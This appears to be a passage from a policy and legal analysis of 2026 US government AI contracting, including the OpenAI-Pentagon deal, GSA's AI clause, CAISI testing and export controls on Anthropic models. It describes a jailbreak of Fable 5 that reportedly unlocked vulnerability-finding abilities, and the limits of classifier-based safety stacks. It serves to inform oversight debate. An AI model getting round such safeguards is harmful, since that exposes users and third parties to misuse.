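Even those rules may not apply to OpenAI. Its 2025 award was an "other transaction", an agreement outside the main procurement regulations in which the two sides write their own rules for disputes. OpenAI did not identify the type of contract when it announced the February deal, but contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) suggest that the deal amended the 2025 award.

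OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but it has not published the notice periods or the procedure. Termination would also come after the disputed use, and would withdraw the whole service even if only one office was responsible. If a court later decided that the Pentagon had not broken the contract, OpenAI might owe damages, and vague words such as "intentionally" make it hard to predict how a court would rule.

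The government might also refuse to stop using a company's technology. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies most heavily on safeguards outside the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that includes classifiers the company operates and updates. Security-cleared engineers help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says that it has "full discretion" over the safety stack and that it has not given the Pentagon models without safety training.

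If this description is accurate, OpenAI can see and control much more than Anthropic, which could neither view military users' prompts nor block them.

The contract papers support part of OpenAI's account. A document dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work with military units, including combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely, so outsiders can't tell who reviews the monitoring or who can override it. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google papers it received, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

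OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only contract excludes. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post with anonymous contributors, replies that a model in a data center could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. This is impractical for some weapons because an enemy could jam the connection, but a model could still select a target from the cloud and send the coordinates to a weapon that needs no further contact.

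Classifiers may also lack the information to recognize a forbidden use. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that its model could not detect whether a human was involved in a decision to attack, and OpenAI's software presumably can't either. A table of phone locations may not show whose phones they are or how the Pentagon obtained the data. Employees with security clearances could ask for this information, but an expert consulted by the Astral Codex Ten contributors doubted that the Pentagon would really involve them in sensitive work.

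The contract may also conflict with the safety stack. If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, the published text does not settle whether OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's right to use the models for "all lawful purposes" prevails. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the department would argue that its right prevails.

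Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI's ability to keep its safeguards depends partly on staying ahead of its rivals.

The safeguards could also expose OpenAI to its own supply-chain designation, since the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude as a supply-chain risk.

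### The request for fewer refusals

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. A second document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an updated contract with the same version number as the first.

OpenAI denied agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft and that the department had removed the wording after the company rejected it. The Pentagon also called it a draft. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

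It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but its explanation confirms that the Pentagon proposed it. The February 6 signature came three days before the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, so the clause may have concerned that unclassified service. A low refusal rate can also serve a legitimate purpose, because military staff have valid questions about explosives and disease. Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to answer questions that its commercial model might refuse.

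### "Safety theater"

Amodei's leaked 1,600-word "safety theater" memo went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal because it "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "cared about preventing abuses", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*.

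In the February 28 post, published before the memo leaked, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It criticized other developers for loosening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

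The criticism of usage policies partly applies to Anthropic, whose two bans were only contract terms. Amodei had good grounds to criticize OpenAI's first contract excerpt, which added almost nothing to the law. His memo predates the March clause, which went further. The safety stack could matter more than either company's wording, but the public can't judge it.

### How employees responded

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the March amendment, which came within days of the contract's announcement, to this public pressure.

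On March 9, a few hours after Anthropic sued, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signers, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Despite that headline, the companies themselves did not file the brief. The employees submitted another brief to the D.C. Circuit on March 13 "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

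In the California brief, the employees called the designation an "improper and arbitrary use of power" and argued that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's restrictions, OnMSFT reported. They said developers' technical and contractual limits protect against misuse. They also warned that punishing a leading American company would hurt the country's competitiveness in AI, according to *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026). Their argument carries some weight because their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

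Google's staff had less success in April. More than 560 of them published a letter on April 27 urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon came out hours later. Google amended its contract the same day, so the letter probably arrived too late to affect the decision.

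### OpenAI's position since July

On July 8 OpenAI published national security principles that repeated its three red lines and presented them as contract terms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Evans also told The Intercept that the signed agreement allowed "no use" of the technology to direct autonomous weapons. The text published in February bans that use only where law or policy requires human control. The company may have obtained stricter terms since then, or its summary may leave out this condition.

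OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, which could bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

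## What do the rules for civilian agencies demand of AI suppliers?

A week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, GSA proposed letting civilian agencies use a supplier's model for any lawful purpose, the same right the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. GSA dropped the idea in June 2026 after companies objected. The contract clause that took effect on October 19 mostly protects government data. It adds to White House rules on how agencies use and buy AI, including a ban on buying language models with a built-in political slant.

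### The OMB memoranda of April 2025

OMB's memoranda instruct agencies, so they bind a supplier only when an agency writes their requirements into a contract. A law journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls them "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into working procedures.

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced two Biden-era memoranda with new ones. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that helps decide disability claims would probably qualify. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, keep trained people in charge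 and offer a way to appeal. If it cannot do all this, it must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

These duties fall on the agency, but it can hardly assess a model without information from the supplier.

The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to solicitations from October 2025 onward. It directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to favor American AI. Agencies must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. The White House (2025) presented both memoranda as a way to speed up adoption. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow progress on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

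Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and neither requires a supplier to give up its usage policy.

### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to put accuracy and objectivity first when a user asks for facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle bars a model from slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

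That exception makes it fairly easy for suppliers to comply. The order lets them disclose such judgments through documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

On December 11, 2025, OMB turned the order into contract requirements with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), addressed to all agency heads. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The law firm notes that the memorandum exempts some models, including those a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration.

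For an ordinary purchase, the agency asks the supplier for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model (often called a model card), guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. If the agency needs to know more, it can ask how the supplier trained the model, how the model performed in bias tests, what filters it runs with and whether a reseller has modified it. Suppliers generally do not have to hand over model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

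A supplier breaches these terms if its model does not follow the two principles. One wrong date in a history answer would probably not be a breach, since the neutrality principle concerns deliberate choices and the truth-seeking principle concerns a model's priorities. But developers constantly choose how a model should handle disputed subjects, and neither the order nor the memorandum gives a test for when such a choice becomes a "partisan judgment".

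The agency must give the supplier a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the supplier fails to fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. The supplier could also face a larger penalty because OMB called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", as quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026). Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while concealing a material breach can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each invoice. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard, so the risk is greatest for a supplier that certifies its model as unbiased without checking.

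Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to answer because suppliers write nearly all the documents that an agency would use to judge them. GSA later tried to address this by reserving a right to run its own tests.

The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

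### What GSA proposed in March 2026

On March 6, 2026, GSA published a nine-page draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSAR 552.239-7001), which it planned to add to its Multiple Award Schedule catalog. The draft was dated February 2026, so GSA had probably written much of it before the president's February 27 order. It came after Hegseth's January instruction to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts.

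The contractor would have had to license its AI system to agencies "for any lawful Government purpose", and could not have revoked that license during the contract. The system could not have refused requests on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's maker. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service from either company.

GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to waive its usage policy and turn off the filters that enforced it, but could have kept the refusals trained into the model. The draft did not settle whether an agency could treat a trained refusal as a breach. The D.C. Circuit was later much less tolerant of such training in Anthropic's case.

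An agency and a contractor could also agree to revise the paragraph containing the lawful-use term when the agency placed an order, so a supplier could have kept its limits with an agency that accepted them. The parties could not change the rules on foreign AI or political neutrality this way.

The government would have owned everything its staff typed into the system and everything the system produced, along with any customized version made for it. Neither the contractor nor the maker could have used this data to train or improve a model for other customers, or to guide their advertising, sales or strategy. When the contract ended, they would have had to delete it all, including backups.

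The draft also required "eyes off" handling. Company staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each time they did. Agencies have good reason to want this, but developers often enforce their usage policies by reviewing suspicious prompts. The draft would have overridden those policies and also made violations harder for developers to discover.

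GSA went further than OMB's preference for American AI by prohibiting any foreign AI system and any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Developers routinely use open-source software and published research from many countries, so a strict reading might have excluded American models too.

Contractors would have had to watch for changes in the model and report them. The main deadlines were:

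- 30 days' notice before bringing in a new company to provide or run the model;
- reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days, or a minor version for 15, before the switch;
- notice within seven days of finding that a change had made outputs significantly more biased or weakened the model's safety guardrails.

GSA evidently wanted some guardrails to remain, but did not want a supplier's own policies to determine which lawful tasks a model would do.

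Agencies could also test the deployed system at any time with benchmarks they did not have to disclose, and suspend its use until the contractor fixed any problems.

### The objections

GSA could argue that an agency shouldn't discover halfway through a project that its supplier disapproves of a lawful task. Standard terms would also save each agency from negotiating with every AI company separately. But suppliers doubted they could do what the clause required.

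*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the main criticisms as the draft's scope, the foreign ban, the unlimited license and GSA's informal way of making the rule. GSA was adding the clause through a routine update of its catalog. It told companies it would consider their comments but not formally respond to them (GSA, 2026).

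The draft covered AI that a contractor used in its work as well as AI that it sold. A consulting firm whose staff used a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency might therefore have had to comply.

The draft also made the contractor responsible for anyone who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI system. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) points out that a contractor might have no realistic way to make them comply. Many commercial AI providers' standard terms do not rule out training on customers' data, and some expressly allow it. The article also warns that connecting a commercial model to an agency's database might create a "custom development" that the government would own.

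Existing schedule contractors would have had 60 days to accept the clause. They could refuse, but GSA might then decline to extend their contracts.

Some of the criticism came from groups that shared GSA's general aims. In its *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorsed safeguards for federal AI in principle. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in its comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the draft would undermine both its own objectives and President Trump's AI policy.

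GSA published a second draft on June 17 and received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the softer rule on foreign ownership but still considered the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so the developer may not know that a federal contractor is using it. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers, clarify the neutrality principles and give contractors time to correct a breach.

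The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that GSA still assumed contractors own and run the models they supply, when most do not. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted by FedScoop. This approach would spare a company from the obligations if it publishes a model but never handles an agency's information, and it would suit Nvidia, which publishes its own models.

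These commenters would have borne the costs of the clause, so they had an incentive to describe it as unworkable. The point about resellers is still persuasive, because a contract cannot bind a company that has not signed it.

### What GSA changed

GSA released the final clause on September 28. The table compares it with the two drafts.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October 19 |
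|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI it covers | AI that a schedule contractor sells or uses in its work | Language models that process government data under any GSA contract, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under discretionary policies | Purposes set in the contract or order; no ban on refusals | The June approach, apparently |
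| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must "maximize" American models; some foreign components allowed | Contractors must still maximize American models |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Who else must comply | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles, such as developer and operator | Subcontractors that handle government data while building or running the model |
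| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs after a neutrality breach | The contracting officer sets a cap | No more than 25% of the order's value |

The end of the lawful-use term was the most important change for frontier AI companies. The June draft let agencies use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with features the supplier already sold commercially. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final clause with the June draft in detail and does not report that the March license returned.

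The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms when they conflict with it. A supplier can therefore keep a usage policy, but not a term that lets it train on customers' prompts.

GSA also scaled back its political neutrality requirements by removing most of the "unbiased AI" wording, but agencies may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". OMB's memorandum remains in force, so an agency may have to add its own neutrality terms to an order. Agencies also have more power to stop using a model. Previously they could suspend use until the contractor solved a problem, and now they can suspend it "at any time".

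The ban on training with government data remained in every revision. Contractors now keep their existing products and any general improvements that do not draw on or reveal government data. This partly addresses the objection about custom developments, but the government still owns work made specifically for it.

Contractors must also say whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with that government's rules. They generally have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to their subcontractors, but not for fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover open-weight models, so PSC's objection still partly applies.

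Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out most of the new deadlines. A contractor must generally give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If a model's maker decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning of the decision. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation it knows about or a security incident that may affect government data. The seven-day deadline for reporting weaker guardrails remains.

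The clause requires the product to give agencies a summary of the steps it records, such as which documents it retrieved. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which developers often cannot provide reliably.

The clause is now in force, but not in every GSA contract. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It applies to solicitations issued on or after October 19, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts through a catalog update on November 6, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA has promised a public comment period on the formal rule but had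 set no dates when it released the clause.

### A reseller caught between two contracts

Suppose a small company resells a frontier model to a federal law enforcement agency through its GSA schedule contract. The company accesses the model through the developer's online service under standard terms, including a usage policy that forbids tracking people without their consent. The agency has lawfully bought phone location data and wants to use the model to identify everyone who regularly visits a certain address.

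Under the March draft, the agency could have insisted on the search, because the use was lawful and the clause overrode the maker's policy. But the maker had signed nothing with the government, so its contract with the reseller would still have applied. The reseller would have broken its contract with the maker if it allowed the search, or its contract with the agency if it forbade it.

The outcome would also have depended on how the limit was implemented. If it had been only a written term, the agency could have run the search, and the maker might never have found out. A filter that blocked the search would have violated the rule against refusals, and the reseller would have been responsible for it despite not controlling it. If the model had refused because of its training, the reseller could have pointed out that GSA did not require retraining.

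The maker might also have discovered the search and closed the reseller's account, leaving the reseller unable to provide the service it owed the agency. The reseller could have recovered its losses from the maker only if their contract allowed that, and standard terms usually let a maker cut off customers who break its policy. The agency could have terminated the reseller's contract for cause, which would have hurt the reseller's chances of winning later contracts.

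The clause now in force makes this conflict less likely, assuming it keeps the June license. If the agency orders a tool for summarizing documents, tracking visitors is outside the contract, so the usage policy doesn't block anything the agency ordered. If the order includes location analysis, the reseller has again promised something the maker forbids and will again be responsible for the breach. The reseller can avoid this by comparing the order with the usage policy before bidding.

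The data rules are harder to avoid. If the maker uses the agency's prompts to train its next model, the reseller has 72 hours after learning of the violation to tell the agency. The reseller should already have passed the training ban down to the maker and used its "best efforts" to check that the maker could comply. Records of those checks would help show that the reseller had met its own duty of care, but Legal 500 warns that contractors remain responsible for models they do not control. The reseller could try to recover its losses from the maker if the maker had agreed to the ban.

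A frontier AI company may refuse to change its standard terms for a small reseller. The reseller could instead offer the model through a government cloud that keeps the agency's data away from the company. It would then probably not need to pass the data rules down to the company. The agency could also buy directly from the company, which would then have to reconcile its usage policy with the government's terms.

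## How does the government get access to a model before release, and can it hold one back?

GSA's clause governs models that a company already sells. Federal experts also test some models before release, because the developers have agreed to let them. No statute gives an agency a general power to approve or reject a new model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

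### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

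The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 but continued the testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

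Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If testers had only the ordinary version and it refused to write malicious code, they would learn little about what it could do once somebody bypassed its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which helps when the test questions are secret, as some about nuclear weapons would be.

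The agreements let CAISI examine a model but apparently not delay its release. NIST describes their purpose as sharing information, keeping the government informed about what models can do, and encouraging "voluntary product improvements". A developer that learns of a dangerous result can fix the model, postpone the release or release the model unchanged.

The public learns little about the test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests. The institute still published some findings, including reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether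 its tests have changed any recent model.

CAISI has also lost two directors since April. The first lasted only days and his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the office as well. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

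Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to notice any softening while the results stay unpublished.

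### The executive order of June 2

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, some officials wanted a more formal arrangement and publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that in May President Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a draft executive order because he worried the policy could dull the country's technological edge. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, which the final text cut to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

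On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, by August 1.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests and a threshold that the agencies were to set. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

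The 30 days therefore come before the partners' early access, not immediately before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1. The partners would then have a month to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the public could use the model to look for them.

The order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI could still test it by agreement. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* called the cyber threshold both the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out. If the threshold is too high, the government will miss dangerous models, but if it is too low, most new releases will soon qualify.

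The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. NIST only has to be consulted, although a month earlier the Commerce Department had presented NIST's CAISI as the industry's main contact for testing. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

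The order includes no approval step. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argued that this was a small concession, because the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The order also leaves open what officials should do if they still think a model is too dangerous to release when the 30 days end.

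A weakness of a voluntary system is that developers can stay out of it. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the possible gaps, along with a definition that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written by the think tank CSIS before June 12, concluded that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry.

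### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse; Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to press reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company told senior officials that a jailbreak could give users the model's full hacking abilities. These included finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

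On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

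Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it turned both models off for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a company that does not know its users' nationality could comply with his letter only by doing so.

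Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and that cybersecurity defenders routinely did such work. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the jailbreak as narrow, saying the researchers had got Fable 5 to report weaknesses in websites they pointed it at. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such information helps defenders far more than attackers.

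If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. Officials may have been more worried that a better jailbreak would unlock the capabilities of the model underlying Fable 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. That concern would have been reasonable, but the government published no evidence for it. The jailbreak also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

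### How export controls reached an online model

Export controls usually work through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists which goods and technologies need a license, and for which countries. But it can also privately notify a single company that particular transactions need a license, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

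Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind and cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

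Lutnick gave the second risk as his reason, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Dawn. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if the letter named the risk, as the regulation requires, but gave no evidence of it.

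Neither power clearly covers a model that people use over the internet. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server that Anthropic controls. Commerce had to adopt two new legal positions to call this an export.

The first was that the model itself is controlled "technology". Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 had covered the weights of some advanced models, but not the models themselves. The Trump administration chose not to enforce even that rule.

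The second was that letting someone use the model remotely counts as a transfer. But BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer who uses cloud software without receiving its source code or underlying technology has not received an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

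Commerce might have a better case if it relied on the model's answers rather than on access to the model. Export law could control a working program for breaking into a power company's network, even if a chatbot wrote it. Mayer Brown thinks the letter may have been meant to cover only dangerous output of this kind. But the license requirement applied to every question a foreigner might ask, including harmless ones.

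The geographic scope is also hard to defend. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person everywhere. Representatives raised some of these questions in a June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), and called the action a "significant new application" of export controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the department had not put the decision through an interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. His answer fits the military intelligence regulation better than it fits the 2018 act, under which an interagency process identifies the emerging technologies that Commerce may control.

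Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Such cases are difficult to win because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Anthropic had used against the Section 3252 designation. A challenger generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks, which probably left the customer with little to sue over, so the two new legal positions remain largely untested.

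### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday, June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

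Mythos 5, the less restricted and more dangerous model, became available again before Fable 5. This order makes some sense for an export control, because the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

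In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organizations. These terms come from Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and DW and the Atlantic Council describe.

It is unclear whether the government could enforce them. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, no license condition required Anthropic to coordinate its future releases. But Commerce had shown that it could shut down the company's best products in an evening, and it could presumably send another letter. The department also published no general explanation of the kind that often accompanies export restrictions, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same treatment.

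A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A few hours is a short time to resolve a technical disagreement about a jailbreak, though it might seem long to an official who believed that foreign spies could already be using the model.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners". The company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and said the government had asked for the limited release. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

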